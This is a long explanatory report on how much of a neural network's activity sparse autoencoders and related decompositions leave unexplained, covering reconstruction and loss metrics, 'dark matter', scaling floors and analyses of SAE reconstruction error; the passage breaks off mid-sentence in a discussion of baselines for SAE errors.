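# The unexplained remainder in unsupervised decompositions of neural networks: how it is measured, reported and handled

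## What does a decomposition of a neural network leave unexplained?

An unsupervised decomposition of a neural network rewrites the network's internal activity as a combination of simpler parts, called components. The method learns these components from the activity itself, without anyone specifying what they should represent. Researchers then try to describe what each component stands for, such as text in Arabic or citations in scientific papers. They decompose the activity because anyone with access to a network can print out every number it computes, but can learn very little from reading those numbers.

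The components of a decomposition don't quite add up to the network's original activity, some of them have no convincing description, and the descriptions of the others often fit loosely. Together, these gaps are the remainder. They matter most where people want to use a decomposition to check an AI system for something dangerous, because the check can find only what the components and their descriptions capture.

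### Activations, and why researchers stopped reading neurons

Most of this work concerns language models. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token. This list, called an activation vector, typically contains a few thousand numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of numbers that an activation vector can contain strongly, weakly or not at all.

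The obvious unit to interpret is the neuron, a single number in the hidden layer of one of the network's processing blocks, but many neurons respond to things with no evident connection. In the standard example, which Anthropic (2023) gave in *Towards Monosemanticity*, one neuron in the image model Inception v1 fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features (properties of the input or of its own computation) than it has dimensions, so the features have to share neurons. If this is right, researchers should look for directions in the space of neuron values, and there are far more of these than neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long review of the field, that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language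 models, and that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

In the autumn of 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay presented as a working hypothesis, estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or less of the cases they sampled. In a more skeptical reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and found that bigger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token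 but a larger number of them, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest.

Going back to neurons would still leave a remainder, and much the same questions about it. Cammarata estimates that 2 to 4 percent of poles are not yet understood. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) got their cleanest results from strong activations, and zeroing the weakest 92.2 percent raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by 2.9 percent. When they switched a neuron off and substituted activity simulated from its written description, they recovered 73 percent of the recoverable damage, and only for strong firings.

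### Three families in one notation

Take *n* activation vectors, each with *d* numbers, and set them side by side as the columns of a matrix *X*. All the methods in this report approximate that matrix in the same form:

*X = WH + E*

The *k* columns of *W* are the components, each a direction or a point in activation space. Each column of *H* gives the amount of each component in one activation, and *E* is the part of the activations that *WH* does not reproduce. For a single activation, *x = Wh + e*, where *e* is the residual. This residual is unrelated to the "residual stream", which is the running total that a language model's layers add to. The three families of methods differ in the constraints they place on *W* and *H* and in how they compute *H*.

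**Matrix factorisation** solves for *W* and *H* together, for a chosen *k*, to minimise the sum of the squared entries of *E*. Without further constraints, infinitely many solutions are equally good, because one can mix the components and unmix the recipes to compensate. Non-negative factorisation forbids negative numbers in *W* and *H*, so components can only add and never cancel. This tends to produce recognisable parts, such as eyes and noses from pictures of faces. However, it requires data without negative numbers, and network activations often contain many.

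Semi-non-negative factorisation drops the non-negativity restriction on *W* and keeps it on *H*. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, applied it to three families of language models with between 100 and 400 components. They also set all but the largest entries of each component to zero, so that each component is a fairly short list of neurons that fire together. They write the equation as *A ≈ ZY*, without the term *E*, so only the approximation sign indicates that there is a residual.

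**Dictionary learning** usually makes *k* much larger than *d*, and then needs a different rule to keep the recipes meaningful. The rule is sparsity: each activation may use only a few components. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the intuition that a whole dataset covers a great many concepts while any one sentence contains few. The common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), itself a small neural network, whose components go by the name of latents. It works in three steps:

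- The encoder computes the recipe from the activation, *h = σ(V(x − b) + c)*, where *V*, *b* and *c* are learned numbers and *σ* is a function that sets most entries to zero.
- The decoder rebuilds the activation from the recipe, *x̂ = Wh + b*.
- Subtraction gives the residual, *e = x − x̂*, and training adjusts the learned numbers to make its squared length small.

SAEs enforce sparsity in several ways. The original SAEs add a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries of *h*, which also shrinks the entries that remain non-zero and so makes the reconstruction too small. TopK SAEs keep only the *K* largest entries. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent and zero any entry below it. Researchers measure the resulting sparsity by L0, the average number of non-zero entries in *h*. Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as the commonly reported range of *K*. One dictionary examined in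 *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) has about 16,000 latents and an L0 near 60, so more than 99 percent of its latents are off on a typical token.

The encoder lets SAEs work at scale. Older dictionary methods search for the best combination of dictionary entries for each new activation, whereas an encoder computes one in a single pass. That combination can be poor, and then the residual contains the encoder's errors as well as anything missing from the dictionary. A transcoder has the same architecture but predicts a layer's output from its input, so its residual is a prediction error.

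**Clustering** is the crudest of the three in this notation. The columns of *W* are cluster centres, and each recipe has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Each activation is represented only by the centre of its cluster, so any difference between the two goes into *E*. The k-means algorithm assigns every point to a centre, however distant, but density-based methods such as HDBSCAN leave points in sparse regions unassigned. The recipe for an unassigned point is all zeros, so its residual is the entire activation.

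### Residual, unexplained component, label gap

An example with invented numbers shows where the remainder is. Suppose an activation on the token "Wimbledon" in a sports report has four entries, *x* = (8, 4, 4, 2). Three of an SAE's latents are active on it, and each writes to only one entry to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Latent | Activity | Label | Activity the label predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
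| 1 | 8 | "tennis" | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | none | nothing |
| 3 | 4 | "places in London" | 2 |

The SAE rebuilds (8, 4, 4, 0). The *residual* is (0, 0, 0, 2): no latent covers the last entry. The squared length of the activation is 64 + 16 + 16 + 4 = 100 and that of the residual is 4, so on the usual way of scoring, the SAE has missed 4 percent. But latent 2 is an *unexplained component*. It does its share of the rebuilding, and nobody can say what it is for. Latent 3 has a *label gap*, since someone who knew only its label would expect half the activity it really shows. What a person could predict from the labels is (8, 0, 2, 0), which differs from the true activation by (0, 4, 2, 2), with a squared length of 24. The residual is a sixth of that. (The pieces add up this neatly only because the three latents are at right angles. Real latents overlap, and their contributions can't simply be summed.)

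The residual is calculated, so two laboratories with the same SAE and the same text will get the same one. Unexplained components and label gaps depend on who explains the components and how strict they are. Most labels now come from a language model, which receives texts where a latent is strongly active and texts where it is not, and generates a description of what the active ones share. A second step scores how well the description matches the latent's actual activity. One kind of remainder can also turn into another. A larger dictionary usually shrinks the residual but adds latents that need labels, and some of what leaves the residual may reappear as components that nobody can explain.

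A latent may fire on inputs its label does not cover, or stay at zero on inputs the label does cover. Barez and colleagues describe a well-known case of the second problem, called absorption, in which a latent for words that start with S does not fire on "short" because a separate latent for "short" encodes the first letter instead.

Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson looked for this sort of failure in the July issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), informal notes that the company asks readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting. They tested latents that Anthropic had earlier showcased, with labels such as brain sciences and transit infrastructure. For each concept, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 snippets of text for relevance, and the researchers checked whether the latent fired anywhere in the snippets where the concept was plainly present. In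 most of those snippets, it did not fire. A passage on how scar tissue stops nerve fibres from growing scored 10 out of 10 for neuroscience, but the brain-sciences latent was zero on every token. For transit infrastructure, the latent that responded to the most snippets was one they could not interpret, labelled "unknown". The test covered only three hand-picked latents and relied on a language model as judge, so it gives little indication of how common the problem is. It does show that a latent can fail to fire on most text about a concept even when its label is right nearly every time it fires.

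### Two things called dark matter

Writers on the subject often call the unexplained part "dark matter", and they mean two different things by it.

In the first sense, dark matter is the set of features that no dictionary contains. This sense comes from Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, in the same July 2024 notes. The company had trained an SAE on a Claude model and, by Olah's count, resolved 13 million features (components, in the vocabulary used here), including some for San Francisco neighbourhoods. But Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and about which streets cross. Olah reasoned that there are presumably at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks for every neighbourhood. This suggests at least two orders of magnitude more features than the dictionary had found, or more than a billion, each correspondingly rarer in the training text.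 Olah suspected that there might also be large numbers of features for memorised passages, and that features below some level of rarity may stay out of reach unless dictionary learning becomes far more efficient.

The argument assumes that each thing a model knows about is a feature with its own direction, but a model might instead represent a particular café by combining directions for the neighbourhood, for cafés and for a name. It also applies a ratio guessed for one city to everything else the model knows. It is hard to fault as an estimate of how many facts lie beyond the dictionary, but its count of missing features is a guess, which Olah put forward as a possibility.

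Engels and colleagues use the term for the reconstruction error, the variance in activations that the SAE does not reproduce. That is a quantity one can compute on any token, and they ran a series of experiments on what it consists of. To interpret them, they propose a model in which the residual is a sum:

*e* = features the dictionary has not learned + a dense part + errors the SAE introduces

The dense part is activity that no small set of directions can capture, such as noise. The introduced errors are the SAE's mistakes in rebuilding features it *has* learned. This equation is an assumption about what activations are made of, and nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check it against.

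If the assumption holds, Olah's dark matter is the first term in the sum. A feature that the dictionary lacks falls into the residual whenever it occurs, but it occurs so rarely that it has little effect on the average error. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a missing feature occurs on one token in ten billion and accounts for a tenth of the activation's squared length when it does. It raises the SAE's error on that token by ten percentage points, but adds only one part in a hundred billion to the average over all text. Even 1.3 billion such features would add only about 1.3 percentage points. An SAE can therefore have a low average error while missing an enormous number of features. Nor does a high average error demonstrate that many are missing, because the dense part and the SAE's own mistakes can also produce it.

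A missing feature also may not show up in full in the residual. Suppose an SAE has no latent for a particular café in the Mission District. If it reconstructs most of the activation from latents for the district and for coffee, the error on that token can stay small. The missing feature would then be spread over latents with sensible labels that don't mention the café.

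## How is the unexplained share measured?

Researchers measure the residual either by comparing an activation's reconstruction with the original, or by substituting the reconstruction into the network and measuring how much worse the network predicts text. In the formulas below, *x* is an activation, *x̂* is its reconstruction, *x̄* is the average activation over a large sample of text, ‖·‖² is a squared length and *L* is the model's loss.

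| Measure | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error (MSE) | average of ‖*x − x̂*‖² | the scale of the activations |
| Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) | average of ‖*x − x̂*‖² ÷ average of ‖*x − x̄*‖² | whether the model uses what is missing |
| Explained variance | 1 − FVU | the same |
| Loss recovered | (*L* baseline − *L* rebuilt) ÷ (*L* baseline − *L* intact) | everything except average next-token prediction |

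None of the four depends on labels. An SAE whose latents nobody can interpret could get a perfect score on all of them.

### Error in the activations

MSE depends on the scale of the activations, so an MSE of 50 may be small at one layer and large at another. Dividing it by the variance of the activations gives the FVU, which is easier to compare across layers and models. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means that the SAE does no better than always predicting the average activation. If the SAE does worse than that, the FVU is above 1.

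Papers that report "explained variance" don't all compute the same thing. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) and *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) use the variance of the error instead of its average squared length. The variance ignores any constant offset, so an SAE whose reconstructions were all wrong by the same vector would get a perfect score. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) rescales every activation to length 1 before computing the error, so that long activations count no more than short ones.

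A more serious problem is that variance can be very unevenly spread over directions. Language models produce extremely large values in a few entries of the activation on a few tokens, often the first token of a text. These "massive activations" can put nearly all the variance along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this direction holds 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers of the models they tested. If *w* is its share, the FVU splits into two parts:

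*FVU = w × FVU along the main direction + (1 − w) × FVU everywhere else*

Their SAEs reconstructed the main direction almost perfectly, so the first term was close to zero, and the second was multiplied by a very small number. On the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33.0 percent of the variance outside the main direction unexplained, about 890 times the reported FVU.

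Qwen is the extreme case. In the published Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, the FVU outside the main direction was only about 2.1 times the total FVU. Leaving out the first token of each text also helps with some models. It cut the main direction's share from 97 percent to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen the share stayed at 99.7 percent. A figure like "99 percent explained" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing *w*.

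A low FVU also doesn't mean that the components are the right ones. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents, only one of them active at a time, could rebuild every activation perfectly and have no interesting structure. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more realistic failure, on artificial data with 3,200 known features. Three of four types of SAE explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, shares a budget of active latents across a batch of tokens and found 3 features. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9 percent of them. But when some features were much rarer than others, all four types explained 71 percent of the variance and found almost only the most common features.

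In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) survey 138 studies and want researchers to treat reconstruction, recovery of known structure and preserved behaviour as separate results.

### Damage to the model's predictions

To measure how well *x̂* preserves the model's behaviour, researchers run the model on ordinary text, replace *x* with *x̂* at one layer, and run the remaining layers as usual. The loss usually rises. An increase of, say, 0.2 is hard to judge, so they compare it with the increase from removing the activation.

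There are several ways to remove an activation, and the choice matters a great deal. Take an SAE with an FVU of 0.20, and suppose the model has these losses (all the numbers are invented):

| What the later layers receive | Loss |
|---|---|
| The original activation | 2.0 |
| The SAE's reconstruction | 2.2 |
| The average activation | 4.0 |
| Zeros | 7.0 |

Loss recovered is (7.0 − 2.2) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0), or 96 percent, against the zero baseline. It is (4.0 − 2.2) ÷ (4.0 − 2.0), or 90 percent, against the average activation. Changing the baseline raises the apparent shortfall from 4 percent to 10 percent for the same SAE.

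The zero baseline is flattering because a vector of zeros can wreck the later layers' computation, and almost anything looks good by comparison. In this example, an "SAE" that had learned nothing and always returned the average activation would recover 60 percent of the loss against zeros. Against the average it would recover 0 percent, which seems the more sensible score, and which matches its FVU of 1. Still, the zero baseline is common, and it is the one in O'Neill and colleagues' formula. (Studies of visual concepts and of circuit diagrams have related ratios, under names such as completeness and replacement scores.)

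Gao and colleagues proposed a way to avoid the baseline. A language model's loss falls fairly predictably as training computation increases, so a developer who knows that curve can find how much computation would produce a model with the same loss as the one using reconstructions. When Gao and colleagues put the reconstructions of their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, into GPT-4, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's computation. Loss recovered for the same SAE, measured against a baseline of zeros, was 98.2 percent.

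The 10 percent figure gives a much better sense of the damage. It refers to training computation, which depends on the amount of text as well as the number of parameters, so it doesn't mean a model a tenth of the size. It describes an SAE from 2024 and a model from 2023, so it can't be used to estimate what current dictionaries lose. The method also needs a loss curve for the model's whole family, which outside researchers rarely have. Two models with the same average loss may also be bad at different things. For example, a damaged GPT-4 might keep most of its factual knowledge but lose a rarer ability that a small model never had.

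Average loss also lets better predictions on some tokens offset worse ones on others. In addition to loss, Gao and colleagues report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's whole set of next-token probabilities has moved. It is never negative, so changes on different tokens can't cancel.

Leaving out the residual can also distort experiments on single latents. Suppose a researcher replaces the original activations with the reconstruction from the invented example, switches off one latent, and measures a loss of 2.3. That is 0.3 above the intact model's loss, but 0.2 of the increase comes from leaving out the residual and only 0.1 from switching off the latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe correcting for this by editing the latent and adding the residual back. Delisle and Tan instead use the unedited reconstruction as their baseline.

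### Less variance explained, better predictions

FVU and loss can move in opposite directions. *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from experiments that replace several layers at once.

Much of a layer's activation is information carried forward from earlier layers, so SAEs trained separately on each layer keep learning the same content. Poduval and colleagues fitted a linear map, plus a constant, to predict a later layer's activation from an earlier layer's. They then trained the later layer's SAE only on the part the map failed to predict. They call this part a "residual", but it is the SAE's target rather than its error. They rebuilt the later activation by passing the earlier layer's reconstruction through the map and adding the SAE's output.

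On Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, ordinary SAEs explained between 82.3 and 90.2 percent of the variance, depending on the number of active latents *k*. ReSAEs explained less at every setting, between 78.0 and 86.4 percent. Yet when the researchers replaced four layers and gave each SAE the activation from a run of the intact model, ReSAEs always had a lower loss than ordinary SAEs. With *k* = 320, the ReSAE loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the intact model.

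A harder test replaces several layers in the same run, so each SAE after the first receives activations that earlier replacements have already changed. On Pythia, ordinary SAEs did better at very low *k*, and ReSAEs did better at *k* = 160 and 320. On the larger Gemma-2-9B, with four to seven layers replaced and *k* = 160, ReSAEs increased the loss by 0.743 to 1.093, and ordinary SAEs increased it by 1.591 to 2.371. Even the smallest of these increases is severe, because a rise of 0.743 means that the probability the model assigns to the correct next token falls by more than half on (geometric) average.

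For ordinary SAEs, the damage from replacing all four Pythia layers together also differed greatly from the sum of the damage from replacing each alone, especially at low *k*. A good loss-recovered figure for one layer is therefore weak evidence about the effect of replacing several.

The comparison is slightly uneven because a ReSAE's reconstruction of a late layer also draws, through the linear map, on the active latents of earlier layers. At equal *k*, it therefore uses more latents than an ordinary SAE's reconstruction does. Ordinary SAEs also usually did better on one other test, which measures how well a misleading association can be removed from a classifier without harming the rest. Still, the main result shows that ranking dictionaries by explained variance can give the wrong order for predictions.

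A likely reason is that FVU weights errors by their size in the activation, while the network may barely use some large quantities and depend heavily on small ones. For example, most modern language models rescale the activation before each block uses it, which discards most of the information in its length. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, swapped either the directions or the lengths of activations between random pairs of tokens. Swapping directions changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping lengths did, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. FVU still counts an SAE's errors in length in full.

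### Adding the labels

In the invented example, the SAE explains 80 percent of the variance. If the latents with accepted labels carry 60 percent of the reconstructed variance, then 48 percent of the total (0.80 × 0.60) is both reconstructed and labelled, 32 percent is reconstructed by latents without accepted labels, and 20 percent is residual. A paper that reported only the explained variance would give 80 percent, although labelled latents account for less than half of the total. Even 48 percent is an overestimate, because it treats each label as explaining all of its latent's activity and so ignores the label gap.

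The multiplication also assumes that components don't overlap. Real components do, so the share carried by one latent has no single value. Suppose two latents contribute (10, 3) and (10, −3) to an activation of (20, 0), which they reconstruct exactly. If only the first has a label, the labelled share depends on how the overlap is counted.

- With the first latent alone, the squared error is 109 out of 400, so it explains 73 percent.
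- If one removes the first latent from the pair, the explained share falls from 100 percent to 73 percent, so it is worth 27 percent.
- If one divides the overlap equally, each latent gets 50 percent.

All three answers are defensible, so a study that reports a labelled share should state which rule it used. Rebuilding the activation from the labelled latents alone gives the share with the most direct meaning, because it measures what is left after discarding everything unlabelled.

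Latents in real SAEs can also cancel, like the 3 and −3 in this example. Delisle and Tan found that their TopK SAEs typically rebuilt the main direction with a group of latents that each point only partly along it, and whose remaining parts can cancel one another. In four models, they took the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage and removed only the part of each contribution that lies outside the main direction. This reproduced 88 to 100 percent of the average damage from removing the whole latent. These latents probably looked important in large part because they cancelled parts of other latents, which is hard to express in a label or a percentage.

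### Residuals across text and image models

Most studies use one or two models and their own settings, so their FVUs are hard to compare. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, trained TopK SAEs in the same way on 30 sets of vectors from text and image models. The figures below are for SAEs with 16,384 latents on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. CLIP appears twice because it matches pictures to texts.

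| Model | Input | *k* = 32 | *k* = 64 | *k* = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nomic Embed v1.5 | text | 0.158 | 0.135 | 0.111 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | text | 0.199 | 0.174 | 0.151 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | text | 0.262 | 0.223 | 0.196 |
| Qwen3-4B | text | 0.272 | 0.235 | 0.209 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | images | 0.340 | 0.292 | 0.252 |
| DINOv2-Large | images | 0.358 | 0.325 | 0.288 |
| BEiT-Large | images | 0.414 | 0.375 | 0.334 |

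The tables label these figures "residuals" and give no formula beside them, so they may not be FVUs. Because all the vectors have length 1, a figure could be the residual's length or its squared length. If 0.414 is a squared length, the SAE misses 41 percent of the BEiT vectors' squared length; if it is a length, the SAE misses about 17 percent. Bangachev and colleagues cite the tables as evidence that the residuals are small, which fits better if the figures are lengths. A squared length equals the FVU only if the average vector is zero. Otherwise the variance is less than 1 and the FVU is higher than the squared length, by an amount that differs between models.

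Comparisons along a row are safe, and they show that allowing more active latents reduces the residual. Comparisons between models are less reliable and also depend on the data. At *k* = 64, the figure for CLIP's text vectors rises from 0.174 on COCO to 0.291 on CC3M, another collection of captioned pictures, while the figure for its image vectors rises only from 0.292 to 0.332. Much of the gap between text and images on COCO therefore comes from the particular captions. The language-model rows also use one vector per caption, averaged over its tokens, so they can't be compared with the per-token FVUs of most SAE studies.

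### Averages and rare failures

An FVU pools all tokens, so tokens with large-norm activations dominate it. Suppose one token has a variance term of 10,000 and a squared error of 100, and another has 100 and 50 (again invented). The pooled FVU is 150 ÷ 10,100, or 1.5 percent. The FVUs of the individual tokens are 1 percent and 50 percent, which average 25.5 percent. The pooled figure does not show that the SAE left half of the second token's variance term unexplained.

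Reconstruction can also fail on the longest activations. Naihin and Stambler compared a standard SAE on Qwen3-8B with two variants in which the choice of latents depends less on the activation's length. All three had an explained variance of about 0.77. On the quarter of tokens with the longest activations, the variants scored 0.33 and 0.25, while the standard SAE scored −184 and its reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the originals. The 0.77 and the −184 can't both come from a plain average over the same tokens, because one quarter at −184 would pull the mean of the four quarters down to about −45. The two figures must come from different samples or different ways of averaging. The exact size of the failure is therefore uncertain, but the comparison still shows that an aggregate score can easily miss a failure on part of the data.

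Average loss has the same problem, because a rise of 0.2 could mean a rise of 0.2 on every token, or a rise of 10 on one token in fifty and no change on the rest.

Some studies now report more than the mean. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* gives the standard deviation and the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of each measure, and sometimes the minimum and maximum. Percentiles reveal a broad group of poorly reconstructed tokens, like the long activations in Qwen3-8B. Breaking results down by subject can also help. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs only on medical questions and answers, and these explained roughly 15 to 20 percent more variance than general-purpose SAEs. This suggests that general dictionaries leave out much that matters in a specialised field.

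Even the 90th percentile doesn't help detect rare failures, because one token in ten lies beyond it. The maximum is better, particularly if the researchers also publish the text on which it occurred, but it covers only the tokens they tested. If they test a million independently sampled tokens and find no failure, they can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about three in a million. That rate still allows thousands of failures in a billion tokens. The bound also holds only for text like the sample, so it doesn't apply to inputs that someone has deliberately sought out because the SAE reconstructs them badly.

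## What is in the reconstruction error, and can it be reduced?

The obvious cure for a dictionary that misses too much is a larger dictionary. Gao and colleagues tested how far this goes by training TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4's activations until they stopped improving. The error fell roughly as a power of the number of latents, but the curves fit substantially better once the formula also included a constant. For *n* latents, with *k* of them active at a time, the formula is

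*error = A × n^(−a) + B*

where *A*, *a* and *B* depend only on *k*. More latents shrink the first term and leave *B* alone. The published coefficients give the following values for 16 million latents, the size of the largest SAE in the study. The errors are on the same scale as the FVU.

| Active latents *k* | Constant *B* | Shrinking term | Total error | Latents needed to halve the shrinking term |
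|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 71 times as many |
| 128 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 23 times as many |
| 512 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 12 times as many |

So at this size the constant already makes up two-thirds to five-sixths of the error. Activating more latents lowers it only slowly, and the formula stops working when *k* approaches the number of entries in the activation, where reconstruction becomes trivial.

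The constant is an extrapolation, though. An SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct every activation perfectly, so the error at infinite width is zero. The fit indicates that part of the error shrinks too slowly for the decrease to be visible at any width tried so far. Gao and colleagues suggest unstructured noise as one possible source of this error. When *n* stored points cover noise in *d* dimensions, the squared error falls only as *n*^(−2/*d*). With *d* = 1,000, halving it would take 2^500 times as many points, so on a graph it would look constant.

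Curvature may also explain some of the error. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling curves to 844 published SAEs covering all 68 layers of the language models Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They compared the curves with the shape of the activations at each layer, including intrinsic dimension (the number of independent ways an activation can vary locally) and how sharply the surface of activations bends. These measurements were better than layer depth alone at predicting how quickly error fell with width at layers held out of the fit. On 150 artificial surfaces where they could vary the two properties separately, intrinsic dimension controlled how fast extra latents reduced the error, and curvature controlled the error left at the largest width.

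Zaher and colleagues' term for this, a wall, is probably too strong. They could fit a floor at only a few layers, because most layers have SAEs at only two shared widths, too few to tell a constant from a slow decline. A curved surface also doesn't by itself imply a floor. Doubling the number of straight segments used to approximate a circle cuts the gap between arc and segment to about a quarter, and one can keep doubling. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, makes the same general point and treats the origin of Gao and colleagues' constant as unresolved.

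### Predicting the residual from the activation

Engels and colleagues examined the residuals directly. They ran 329 published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 300 stretches of text. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each stretch because early tokens are easier for SAEs to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activations. They used 150,000 to fit their predictions and the rest to test them.

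For each SAE, they first fitted a linear probe (a weighted sum of the activation's entries) to predict the residual's squared length. The probes explained 70 to 95 percent of its variance, although the layer-by-layer results were weaker in the first few layers and fell steeply in the last few. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity, the activation's length or the model's loss on the token, did much worse outside the earliest layers.

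This is what one would expect if the residual consists largely of features that the dictionary lacks, even though a squared length is not generally a linear function of the vector. Suppose that these features are orthogonal to one another and to everything else, and that feature *i* is either absent or present with a fixed strength *sᵢ*. The squared length of the residual is then the sum of *sᵢ*² over the features present. A linear probe whose direction is the sum of the feature directions, each multiplied by its strength, gives exactly that sum. Real features overlap and vary in strength, so a real probe would be less accurate.

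Engels and colleagues then tried to predict the whole residual, including its direction, with a linear map from the activation. In the "Wimbledon" example at the start of this report, the SAE failed to rebuild the fourth entry. If it failed in the same way on every token, a map that copied the fourth entry would predict the residual perfectly. Their maps explained 15 to 72 percent of the residual's variance, and they explained less for wider SAEs and for SAEs with more active latents.

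The map's output had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the activation, so the map does more than correct for shrinkage. The Gemma reconstructions are about 10 percent shorter than the originals, and a map that only corrected for this would produce output pointing almost exactly along the activation, with a similarity near 1.

The map gives a way to divide up the residual. Its prediction is the *linear* part, and whatever it fails to predict is the *nonlinear* part. In the middle layers, for a fixed number of active latents, the nonlinear part took up a nearly constant share of the activation's variance as the dictionaries grew. All of the improvement from width came out of the linear part. Engels and colleagues therefore split the FVU at any given width into three:

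- **Absent features** are the amount by which the FVU exceeds its fitted constant, so more latents would remove it.
- **Linear error** is the gap between that constant and the nonlinear part. A linear map can predict it, but more latents don't seem to remove it.
- **Nonlinear error** is the part that neither the SAE nor the linear map reproduces.

The boundary between absent features and linear error depends on extrapolating two trends to SAE widths that nobody has trained. The flat trend in the nonlinear part also comes from two layers, layer 12 of the smaller Gemma model and layer 20 of the larger. At the other layers examined in detail, the nonlinear part fell somewhat as the SAEs grew, although there were few SAEs to check this on.

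Large SAEs also did badly on the same tokens as small ones. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant gave a good prediction of a larger SAE's squared error on that token, so someone can train a small SAE to find the tokens that a large one will reconstruct badly. On a sample of 100 tokens, the linear part of the error shrank as SAE width increased, while the nonlinear part mostly stayed the same.

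### Testing the split

"Nonlinear" here describes what is left after a regression, so it doesn't establish that the network stores anything nonlinearly. Engels and colleagues hypothesize that the linear part consists mostly of unlearned features and dense activity, and the nonlinear part mostly of errors that the SAE introduces.

They tested this on artificial activations, using an SAE's reconstructions, which are sparse sums of known latents, in place of the original activations. They removed some latents from the dictionary to create absent features, added noise to the activations to simulate the dense part, and added noise to the SAE's output to simulate introduced errors. The method separated the two kinds of noise quite well. Its estimate of the dense part had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise in the activations, and its estimate of the introduced errors had a correlation of 0.90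 with the noise in the output. The estimates' correlations with the other kind of noise were 0.10 and 0.14.

But the method failed when they replaced the SAE's latents with 100,000 random directions. Even without added noise, the supposedly nonlinear part changed with the number of missing features, when it should have stayed constant. So the split works only if real features are arranged like an SAE's latents, and the method is partly meant to help find out whether they are.

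In further experiments on real models, a linear probe predicted the size of the nonlinear part less accurately than the size of the linear part, which fits the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer unlearned features.

The researchers also trained a new SAE on each part, starting from a dictionary with about 16,000 latents where the two parts were roughly equal in size. The new SAE had an FVU of about 0.54 on the linear part and 0.59 on the nonlinear part. A language model wrote explanations for 1,000 latents from each and then tried to predict from the explanations where the latents fire. It did about 5 percentage points better for the latents from the linear part. Both differences run in the expected direction, but they are small for two things that are supposed to differ in kind. An SAE that explains 41 percent of the nonlinear part has also found plenty of structure in something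 that should be mostly mistakes. (The mistakes could have structure of their own, for example because the SAE makes similar ones on similar inputs.)

Finally, they added each part back to the reconstruction and measured how much of the lost performance returned. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, with the linear part perhaps restoring slightly more. This is evidence against treating the nonlinear part as noise that the model ignores.

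### Errors worse than random?

In March 2024 Wes Gurnee reported that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. The change, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, was about 2 to 4.5 times as large, as quoted in *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026), which repeats the test on another model. Gurnee called the errors pathological, and they seemed to show that SAEs were systematically missing something important.

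However, a random direction is a weak baseline. Real activations vary a great deal along some directions and very little along others, and changes along the low-variation directions may have little effect on the model's output. Noise spread evenly over all directions would then have much of its length in directions where it does little harm.

Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel tried a more natural baseline, pushing the activation towards another activation, either a real one or a random one with matching statistics. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found that this baseline is flawed because the push from *x* towards *y* is *y − x*, which partly erases *x*, and erasing the original activation is especially damaging. They instead used the difference between two other activations, which is still a direction along which activations vary but does not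 depend on *x*.

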